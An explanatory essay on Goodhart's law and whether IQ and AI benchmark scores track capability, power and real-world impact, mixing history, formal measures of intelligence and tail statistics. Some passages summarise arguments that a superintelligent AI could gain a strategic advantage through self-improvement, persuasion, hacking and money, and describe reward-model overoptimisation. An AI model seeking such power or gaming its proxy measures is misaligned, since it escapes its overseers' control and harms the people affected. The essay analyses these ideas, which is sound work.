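# Goodhart's law and measured intelligence: do test scores track the power to change the world?

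## What is Goodhart's law, and what do intelligence scores stand in for?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about the money supply in 1975. People now apply it to hospitals, police forces, universities and machine learning. Each case involves a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of one that matters more but is harder to measure.

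Intelligence is hard to measure, so people usually rely on two kinds of proxy. Psychologists give people IQ tests, and AI developers run their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores matter mainly as evidence of capability, meaning what a person or an AI system can do across tasks, including tasks that no test contains. People discussing geniuses or superintelligent machines are usually interested in power, which is even further removed from the scores. Power is the capacity to bring about the outcomes one wants in the world, including against resistance. Nobody can observe power directly either, so observers judge it from impact, the change someone actually makes. Impact is imperfect evidence, since a powerful person may leave the world alone and a weak one may change it by accident.

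An argument from a test result to a changed world therefore passes from score to capability, from capability to power, and from power to impact. Even when each link looks strong, the overall relation can be much weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores correlate 0.8 with capability and capability correlates 0.5 with power, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. If the relations are linear and the score is related to power only through capability, then score and power correlate at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly separate AI's technical capability from its deployment, and its deployment from the transformation of society. They attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters to people predicting different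 stages.

### From the money supply to examinations

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and one of his early tasks was to test whether the demand for money was predictable. If the amount of money people hold moves steadily with incomes and interest rates, a central bank can learn something about spending and inflation by watching the money supply. The estimates he published in 1970 showed a fairly stable relationship, and the Bank used them as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit in 1971. Broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his equation broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thinks the change of rules caused much of the breakdown. Banks now competed so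 hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed, which increased broad money without reflecting any spending.

The pattern of failures intrigued Goodhart. In most developed countries the equations became unreliable during those years, and the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain, narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred, stayed predictable. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he jokingly proposed "Goodhart's law", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control the economy. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The evidence was thin, and it came from years that also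 included an oil shock and a property crash. It carries weight because it compares chosen measures with unchosen ones, and the oil shock hit both.

Goodhart's law does not hold in every case. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, gives hand-washing as a counterexample. Governments saw that hand-washing was associated with less disease and pressed food workers and schoolchildren to do more of it. The association held because washing removes germs. Pressure on a proxy does little harm when the proxy itself causes the outcome people want. Test scores rarely do, since raising a score does not in itself make anyone more able.

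The American psychologist Donald Campbell had already reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his anecdotes concerns tests of ability. In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that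 test.

Campbell thought achievement tests might be valuable indicators when teachers teach normally and aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching. The same test can therefore be a good measure in one school and a bad one in another.

The best-known wording of the law also comes from writing about examinations. In *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". Hoskin (1996) had said nearly the same thing a year earlier in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, writing that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern traced this practice back to a 1792 proposal at Cambridge to give every answer a numerical mark so that examiners could rank the candidates. In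 the sentence after her well-known line, she made the narrower point that the more everyone expects a good examination performance, the worse the examination becomes at telling candidates apart.

### What an IQ score is

An IQ test is a set of short tests in which a person might define words, repeat strings of digits backwards, complete visual patterns, and arrange blocks to match a picture. The raw points mean little alone, so before releasing the test, the publisher gives it to a norm group, a large sample meant to resemble the population. The examiner then uses a table to convert a person's points into a score based on how they would rank among people of the same age in that group. Scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Someone who does better than about 84% of people gets 115, and doing better than about 98% earns 130.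 Roughly one person in 740 scores 145 or higher.

An IQ is thus a rank written as a number, and it has no natural unit. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, and the step from 100 to 115 need not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 130 to 145. The conversion produces the bell curve, so the curve is not evidence that intelligence itself is distributed that way. Scores at the top of the scale are also based on very few people. A norm group of 2,000 contains about three people who belong at 145 or above, and probably nobody at 160 or above, a level that the curve assigns to one person in about 32,000.

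Why add up such different tests at all? Because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904, and psychologists since have found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests. Spearman's summary of the pattern was a general factor, or *g*. In the simplest version of his model, a person's result on test *i* is

*xᵢ = λᵢ g + sᵢ*

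where *g* is common to all the tests, *sᵢ* is a part specific to that one test, and the loading *λᵢ* records how strongly the test reflects the common part. With everything on a standard scale and the specific parts unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis runs this backwards: it starts from the table of correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce it. A total over many tests estimates *g* fairly well, because a person's specific strengths and weaknesses partly cancel.

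The general factor describes how differences between people line up across tests, but it doesn't explain why they do. Spearman suspected a single mental energy, while his critic Godfrey Thomson showed that many small abilities would produce the same table of correlations if each test drew on an overlapping subset of them. The equation also shows how the score can fail as a proxy. Practice on one kind of puzzle can raise *sᵢ*, and therefore *xᵢ*, without changing *g*.

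### How a benchmark works

The builder of an AI benchmark collects tasks, sets a correct answer or an automatic check for each, and decides how to turn the results into a score. For multiple-choice questions, the score is usually the percentage correct. For programming tasks, a computer runs the AI system's code and checks whether it behaves as required. Essays and other open-ended work need a grader, either a person or another AI model with a marking scheme. Many builders also give the tasks to human experts for comparison, and some keep some tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Analysts then combine results from many benchmarks into an index, much as an IQ test combines many short tests.

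Unlike an IQ test, a benchmark normally has no norm group, so a score of 80% means that the system solved four tasks in five, however other systems did. That makes the score easier to interpret than an IQ in one way, but harder in another, because it depends heavily on which tasks the builder chose. A percentage also has a maximum, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

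A test score can also tell us less about a machine than about a person. A person who passes a bar examination can almost certainly also follow a conversation, find the courtroom and notice that a client is lying about a date. In people, those abilities tend to come with the ability to pass, so examiners never had to test for them. A machine that passes the same examination may lack them. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is said to measure. Evidence of construct validity has to come from the population to which the claim applies.

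### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures called "Goodhart's law" into four kinds. In its set-up, someone has a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on *M*. This is selection, which means picking the highest scorers from a group without changing anyone in it.

In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, *M = G + noise*. Suppose a school admits the hundred highest scorers on its entrance test. Many of them are very able, but many were also lucky on the day, since luck makes a high score easier to reach. If the school tested them again, their average would fall. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly benign when extreme noise is rare, since the hundred are still abler on average than the applicants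 the school turned away. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents that uses the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, calls this the easiest variant to correct, because someone who knows how noisy the measure is can lower the estimate to match. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising hard for a proxy can be useless or even harmful, depending on how common extreme differences are between the proxy and the thing it stands for.

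Goodhart's own case probably contained some of this. Central banks tended to choose the monetary measure that had been steadiest until then, and the steadiest record among several is partly luck. If luck were the only cause, the chosen measure would have become about as reliable as the others. It did worse than they did, so there was another cause as well.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches values far outside the range in which anyone checked the relationship between the score and what it stands for. Speed at arithmetic is a decent sign of mathematical ability in a class of ten-year-olds, but a pocket calculator would beat them all with little or no mathematical ability. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The observer may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, or a different process may generate the extreme values, as with the calculator. The measuring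 instrument can also fail, as with the wind gauges they mention that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. An examination has a similar defect if the ten best candidates all solve its hardest question.

The causal variant needs an intervention, an action that changes the people or systems being measured. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose results correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests in general. A teacher drills the whole class in test-taking. Scores rise on both tests, but the correlation between them probably drops, because test-taking skill no longer varies much from student to student. The class may be no worse off, but each score now predicts the other less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems optimised against an imperfect automatic judge, gives a similar hypothetical example. Suppose informative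 answers tend to be long. A judge that has learned to favour length will then reward longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. In Texarkana, the schools wanted children to learn, while the contractors wanted to earn their fee and could do so by raising test scores even if the children didn't learn. Whether a failure is adversarial or causal depends on who acts. Manheim and Garrabrant count it as causal if a head teacher alters the grades she uses to judge her own school, because she has made her own measure unreliable, but as adversarial if a teacher makes the same changes to please her.

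In practice, the variants occur together. A university uses test scores to select among applicants who have already paid for coaching. An AI developer trains a system to score higher on a measure and then releases the version that scored highest, which adds selection on top of training.

### Where the chain can break

Selecting for very high scores can reach a range where the score no longer measures what it did at lower levels. A test that sorts ordinary applicants well may sort the top one in ten thousand badly, and searches for geniuses or for the best AI model look only at the top. Whether this happens depends on how the gap between score and ability varies at the top, and on whether the same process produces both moderate and very high scores.

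Training can raise a test score without raising the ability it stands for, but it can also raise both. A student who prepares for a mathematics exam usually learns some mathematics, and a developer who trains a model to pass programming tests may end up with a model that programs better. The worrying case is Texarkana, where scores rose without the learning they stood for. Telling the two cases apart requires testing on tasks that were not part of the training.

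Scores could also fail to track power even if a test measured capability perfectly, because power also depends on money, allies, legal authority, machinery, the time experiments take, and luck. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent can acquire most of these, as clever people without money sometimes do, in which case they are more products of capability than limits on it.

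## Why expect more intelligence to bring more power?

Some of the best-known writers on advanced AI think that money, weapons and allies come from intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues this in the essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). Five million years ago, he writes, predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had armour, horns and venom. Our ancestors had soft fingers and could not cut stone or melt metal with their bodies. An observer would have found it absurd that their descendants might one day fly across continents or alter DNA. Humans can now do both because a brain can find long, indirect routes to things that the body cannot do directly.

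Yudkowsky uses the same story against people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money, since humans invented both guns and money. He also thinks these people have too narrow an idea of intelligence. They picture a chess grandmaster with poor social skills, but he means everything the human brain can do, including charming and persuading others, which is much broader than anything an IQ test covers.

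The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans dominate them because we have cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. In a short essay with the same title, Bostrom (2009) called brain power arguably the chief factor limiting the pace of civilisation. The book names six areas in which great ability would give an AI a strategic advantage: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI that was very good at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to become good at the rest. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the resulting premise as the claim that a superintelligence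 would have the cognitive and physical means to control any resource on Earth. The physical means are harder to establish, because the AI would have to acquire them by thinking and communicating.

### Optimisation power

In October 2008 Yudkowsky tried to put a number on the ability to steer the world, in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. List every possible outcome and rank them by how much the agent wants them. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, and compare that count with the total:

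*optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)*

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means chance alone would do as well half as often. Suppose someone wants to turn on all ten switches on a panel. The switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings. Only one has every switch on, so reaching it counts as 10 bits. With nine switches on, 11 settings are at least as good (ten with a single switch off, and one with none off). That gives log₂(1,024 ÷ 11), or about 6.5 bits.

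This count treats all the settings as equally likely beforehand. If five of the switches turn on automatically every morning, only 32 settings remain possible, and the same final result counts as 5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, therefore includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. These probabilities are easy to work out for switches, but nobody knows how likely an outcome would have been without a particular president or company. Yudkowsky accepts that the measure can't be calculated exactly for most real problems and offers it as a standard to reason with.

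One reader of the post objected that wealth and political power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Someone who pays an electrician to set the switches gets the same 10 bits as someone who works out the wiring. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone relies on the engineers who designed it. Yudkowsky answered a day later in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He measures intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources the agent used, or by the earlier optimisation that went into making the agent. He also requires that the agent be able to work across many domains. But there is no obvious unit for the resources. An agent that uses little time may use a lot of electricity or money, so the ranking of agents depends on which resource one counts.

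### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine or animal. They objected to IQ because it ranks a person within a group, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. After surveying psychologists' definitions, they summarised intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

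In their formal version, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect reward. Almost any game or test fits this format. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and it wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. With heavily biased coins, a good learner would notice the bias after a while and change its guess.

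The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is then

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K(μ)* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−*K*), so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much.

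There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter cannot weight them all equally. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on this principle too. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the weights need some other justification, and different weights can change which agent ranks as most intelligent.

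Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low Υ because it does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, has the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that, for the same reason, turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

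### The trap in these definitions

If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, then more intelligent agents are better at achieving their goals by definition. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that this standard would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition becomes a problem only when someone combines it with a test result, arguing that an AI with a very high score is very intelligent and can therefore achieve almost anything. In that argument, "intelligence" means test performance in the first step and success at achieving goals in the second.

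Legg and Hutter's formula avoids part of the trap. Two agents in the same environment have the same actions available, so money and allies count as features of the environment and add nothing to an agent's intelligence. The formula also averages over all computable worlds, while power concerns only ours, which presumably has a very small weight. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each, "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes again. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

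Bostrom also distinguishes test scores from power. If we learned that some future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving IQ questions.

The open question is therefore whether people or machines that solve more test tasks also get more of what they want. Answering it requires cases where intelligence differs and power can be judged separately from it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom rely most on the difference between humans and other apes.

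### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, and the two species still share most of their DNA, but human brains are about three times as large. Humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees survive in the wild only where humans leave them enough forest. Oxford University Press, Bostrom's publisher, writes that if machine brains come to surpass ours as ours surpass those of other animals, the machines could become as powerful relative to us as we are to the animals.

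Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionally exceptional power. If it did, people with extremely high IQs would be solving the world's major problems, and mostly they aren't. Yudkowsky replied that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets either, which doesn't show that humans can't. All humans have nearly the same brain design, so the differences among them show little about what a different design could do. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed the best human players. No person could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone. If Yudkowsky is right, we can't infer how strongly intelligence and power are related among machines from how strongly IQ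 and power are related among people.

The range of human ability may be wider than he assumes. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, measures it in chess using the Elo system, which rates players by their results against each other. A beginner scores around 300, and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score about 3,600. The gap between beginner and champion is more than three times the gap between champion and perfect play. But chess may be misleading because it has a ceiling. Once two players almost never lose, more skill can barely raise their ratings, and many real tasks have no such limit.

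A more serious objection is that greater intelligence may not be what made humans powerful. David Chapman, a writer trained in AI research, makes this argument in *Better without AI*, as quoted by a reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy. Chapman says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and he says nobody thinks people suddenly became cleverer before the industrial revolution.

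Chapman's first claim goes too far. Long before farming, people cooked their food, hunted large animals and settled on several continents, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But the timing still supports him. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Since farming began, human brains have changed little and human power has grown enormously. One of Yudkowsky's examples also fits Chapman's account better than his own. He says someone from 1517 could look at the design of an air conditioner and not see that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people today and lacked only the knowledge accumulated over the next five centuries.

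Research on cultural evolution supports the same conclusion. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, DeLong summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that humans are not much smarter than other apes, but mature slowly and so have longer to learn from others. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory. Henrich describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers had not learned how to find and prepare the food there. He also describes isolated groups that became too small and lost the ability to make boats and other complex tools.

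Defenders of the analogy can accept all of this and reply that chimpanzees had just as much time and accumulated almost nothing. They can argue that intelligence made culture possible, and culture then multiplied its effects. Bostrom makes nearly the same argument in the preface to his book, saying that a modest advantage in general intelligence compounds as each generation builds on the last. This explains why power came late, but it makes the comparison less useful as a guide to machines. If power depends on intelligence and accumulated knowledge together, we cannot tell from the gap between humans and chimpanzees how much intelligence adds once the knowledge exists.

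An AI would also start with much of human culture, because developers train AI systems on a large share of what humans have written, and it can copy what it learns to other machines in minutes. Human experts each need 20 or 30 years of training, and new ones must be trained as the old ones die. Chollet had pointed out that children who grow up without human contact fail to develop normal intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that human brains evolved where other people were always present, just as eyes evolved where there was light, so children's need for company doesn't prove that every possible mind would need it.

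*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the human-chimpanzee analogy has a sample size of one. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and the cleverest animal in a forest doesn't generally seem to control it. This suggests a threshold below which extra intelligence brings modest advantages, and above which a species begins to accumulate knowledge and its power grows sharply. Vinding argues that a species can go from no language to language, or from no cumulative technology to some, only once, and that later gains merely extend what it has.

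In a written conversation in 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Ngo had once found the argument from evolution fairly compelling, but became less convinced after looking at the details. He said that culture caused part of the sudden human rise, and that no similar shift will occur when developers train an AI. Yudkowsky expected other thresholds. For instance, developers can run more and more of an AI, while human brains cannot merge or grow at will. Ngo replied that people will do whatever AI systems cannot yet do, so the impact of AI should grow more smoothly than that of early humans, who had no other intelligent species to fill their gaps. The human record can't settle the disagreement, because it contains only one threshold and nobody has seen what lies above it.

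### Marginal returns to intelligence

It is more useful to ask how much power a little more intelligence would add, with everything else unchanged, than to ask whether intelligence brings power. Economists call this added benefit a marginal return. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses that example in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and proposes looking at intelligence in the same way, by asking what else would run short once intelligence was plentiful.

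Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Some processes in the outside world, such as cell division and animal growth, run at a fixed pace. Some questions need data that nobody has yet. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow many projects down, for example through clinical trials. Physical laws also set limits that no intelligence can overcome, such as the speed of light. Amodei expects most of these limits to be tight at first and to loosen later. For example, a clever biologist cannot make mice grow faster, but might design an experiment that works in a dish instead.

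Amodei's limits matter much more for some goals than for others. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that it sounds wrong to promise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, together with a trip to Mars and cures for cancer and ageing. Of these goals, the limits affect the proof least, since it needs no patients or rockets. An AI's success in mathematics is good evidence of high returns to intelligence in that field, but much weaker evidence about medicine.

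In other cases, people have plenty of wealth and authority but lack knowledge. Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful people alive, died of smallpox in 1774. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* recounts that in the same year a dairy farmer protected his wife and children by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for the method, but he could not tell it apart from the remedies of countless healers. This supports the view that knowledge brings power. It supports the same view of intelligence less clearly, because the farmer needed familiarity with cows more than a brilliant mind.

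In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over millions of years that additional brain tissue became more valuable during human evolution. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection favours it only while the extra tissue increases the number of surviving offspring enough to make up for that energy. The extra tissue presumably became more valuable because the brain was also becoming better organised. However, Henrich's account predicts the same growth, because the more an animal's neighbours know, the more it gains from a brain that can learn from them.

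### Predicting a coin flip

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a way to compare the returns in different fields. It concerns prediction, which is only part of intelligence, and it uses information theory, where the uncertainty of a fair coin flip is 1 bit. *X* is what a forecaster can observe, and *Y* is what the forecaster wants to predict. The predictable information *E* is how much knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. The complexity *C* is how much information a perfect forecast requires. Observations that lead to the same forecast are grouped together, and *C* is the average number of bits needed to record which group the observation belongs to. Predictive efficiency is *E ÷ C*.

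In his example, someone flips 100 fair coins and then flips one more coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads among the first 100. If 55 of them landed heads, the last coin has a 55% chance of heads. To forecast the last flip, you need only the number of heads among the first 100, not their order. Recording that number takes about 4.4 bits on average, which is less than if all the counts from 0 to 100 were equally likely, because the number is usually close to 50.

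Knowing the count of heads barely helps to predict the last flip. The count usually differs from 50 by about five, and a coin with a 55% chance of heads still has 0.993 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over all the possible counts, the predictable information is about 0.007 bits. Gietelink Oldenziel gives 0.02, which is nearly three times as much. The efficiency is therefore about 0.0017, rather than his 0.0046, which strengthens his point. A forecaster who counts the heads will guess the last flip correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for one who doesn't. He suggests that long-range political forecasting is similar, in that forecasters can learn a great deal and become only slightly more accurate.

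The ratio is an average, though, and marginal returns can differ from it. Suppose the forecaster records only whether heads or tails were in the majority, breaking ties at random. That takes a single bit and captures about 0.0046 of the 0.007 bits. The remaining 3.4 bits add only about 0.0026. Per bit recorded, knowing the majority therefore yields about six times as much as the remaining detail, and it is enough to guess correctly 54% of the time in this game.

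One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel is that an intelligent agent would do very well at this game. It would quickly see that the last flip is close to even, give that answer, and spend its effort where more thought would help more. Low returns in one field don't imply low returns to intelligence as a whole, because an intelligent agent can switch fields. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post had made a related point about games, which range from fair roulette, where skill is useless, through blackjack to chess. Someone who can choose the game will choose chess. The reply is weaker for an agent that cannot choose, such as a government facing an epidemic, or one whose goal depends on a step that nobody can predict.

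Even a poor forecast can be valuable if enough money depends on it. Suppose a bookmaker offered even odds on the last flip in every round. A gambler who counted the heads and staked the right fraction of their money each time could expect to double it about every 140 rounds over the long run, according to a result the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. The gambler would lose this advantage once the bookmaker started counting too.

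## How far can an imperfect measure be pushed?

When many people take a test, the top scorer is usually not the most able, even if the test is good. The physician Gregory Lewis (2014) collected similar cases from other fields in *Why the tails come apart*. Height helps a great deal in basketball, yet many thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player do not play professionally. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time.

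One possible explanation is that too much of a useful trait does harm. A very tall player may lose agility, for example. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but he found the pattern too widespread for every case to involve one, and his own explanation is purely statistical. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If ten people are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence (+4), a normal distribution has about 400 people between +3 and +4. There is only about one chance in five that any of the ten is also at +2 or above in conscientiousness, but about nine of the 400 should be. Someone at +3 in intelligence and +2 in conscientiousness is richer than someone at +4 in intelligence with average conscientiousness. So although the ten are richer on average, the richest person is probably not one of them.

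### The normal case

The size of this effect is easy to calculate when both quantities follow a bell curve. Let *M* be the measure and *G* the goal, each on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *ρ* be their correlation. If the two are jointly normal, then

*G = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) Z*

where *Z* is a standard normal variable unrelated to *M*. Among people who all score *m*, *Z* averages zero, so their average goal is

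*E[G | M = m] = ρm*

With a correlation of 0.5, people who score +4 average only +2 on the goal. About one person in 32,000 reaches +4, while one in 44 reaches +2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. (Lewis calls the 0.5 in his version of this calculation an R-square, but it has to be the correlation itself.)

The computer scientist Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through the same effect in raw units. He imagines a government that tests 2,000 health treatments. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each trial adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. A treatment with a result of 4 has an expected quality of 2, because quality and noise vary equally and so contribute equally to a high result. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9, and quality accounts for only a tenth of the result on average.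 In general, quality's share is the variance of the goal divided by the variance of the measure, which equals *ρ²*. The treatment with the best result still has the highest expected quality, as long as every trial is equally noisy.

Selecting harder therefore keeps helping in the normal case, though more and more slowly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, puts the top score among *N* candidates at about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean. The real share of that gain stays at *ρ²* however large *N* is. Doubling the gain means raising *N* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand candidates to a trillion.

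Suppose a million people take a test that correlates 0.7 with ability. The top scorer will score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean and has an expected ability 3.4 standard deviations above it, a level only one person in 3,000 reaches. But the chance that the top scorer is the ablest of the million is a few per cent. Lewis points out that the top scorer is still the best bet, because although someone else is probably better, we can't tell from the test who that is.

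### The same correlation in two directions

The formula also works in reverse, so people at *g* on the goal have an average score of *ρg*. Suppose impact is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of ten. Suppose also that the logarithm of impact correlates 0.3 with ability. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

People at +4 in ability (an IQ of 160) then average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in log impact. Their median impact is about 16 times (10^1.2) that of the typical person. Each extra standard deviation of ability doubles the median impact, because 10^0.3 is about 2. People at +4 are also about 100 times as likely as the average person to become one-in-a-million achievers. However, about one in ten people at +4 has less impact than the typical person.

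Someone whose impact is one in a million is at +4.75 in log impact, so their expected ability is 0.3 × 4.75, or about +1.4. That is an IQ of 121, which about one person in 13 reaches. Fewer than one in 200 people with this much impact have an ability of +4 or more, because people that able are so rare.

The factor of 16 and the IQ of 121 follow from the same correlation, so neither counts against the other, even though the first can be cited as evidence that intelligence brings power and the second as a reason to doubt it. The factor of 16 is more useful for predicting what an exceptionally able agent will do. Extending the same line to an agent at +10 would give a median impact 1,000 times the typical one, but no human data reach that far, and the line could bend long before that point.

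### When large errors are common

The normal case is reassuring partly because extreme values are so rare in it. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) consider what happens when the discrepancy between score and goal has a heavier tail, so very large values are more common. They treat the score as the goal plus the discrepancy, as in the regressional variant, and assume the two are independent.

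A score of 10 can come from a goal value of 5 and a discrepancy of 5, or from a goal value of 0 and a discrepancy of 10. If both follow standard normal distributions, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because a value of 10 is so improbable. High scores therefore usually combine a high goal value with a large discrepancy. If both instead have densities proportional to 1/(1 + *x*)⁴ for positive *x*, which fall far more slowly, the uneven split is about 115 times as likely as the even one. A very high score then usually comes from one huge value and one ordinary value, and if huge discrepancies are more common than huge goal values, the huge value is usually the discrepancy.

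Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) later proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, but their result for heavy tails needs slightly stronger conditions. The discrepancy must be subexponential, which means roughly that a very large sum of two independent draws almost always comes from one very large draw. The goal's tail must also be lighter than the discrepancy's by more than a factor proportional to the score. Under these conditions, as the pass mark rises, the average goal of those who pass returns to the average of the whole population, because all the selection has gone into finding large errors. If instead the discrepancy's tail shrinks faster than every exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit.

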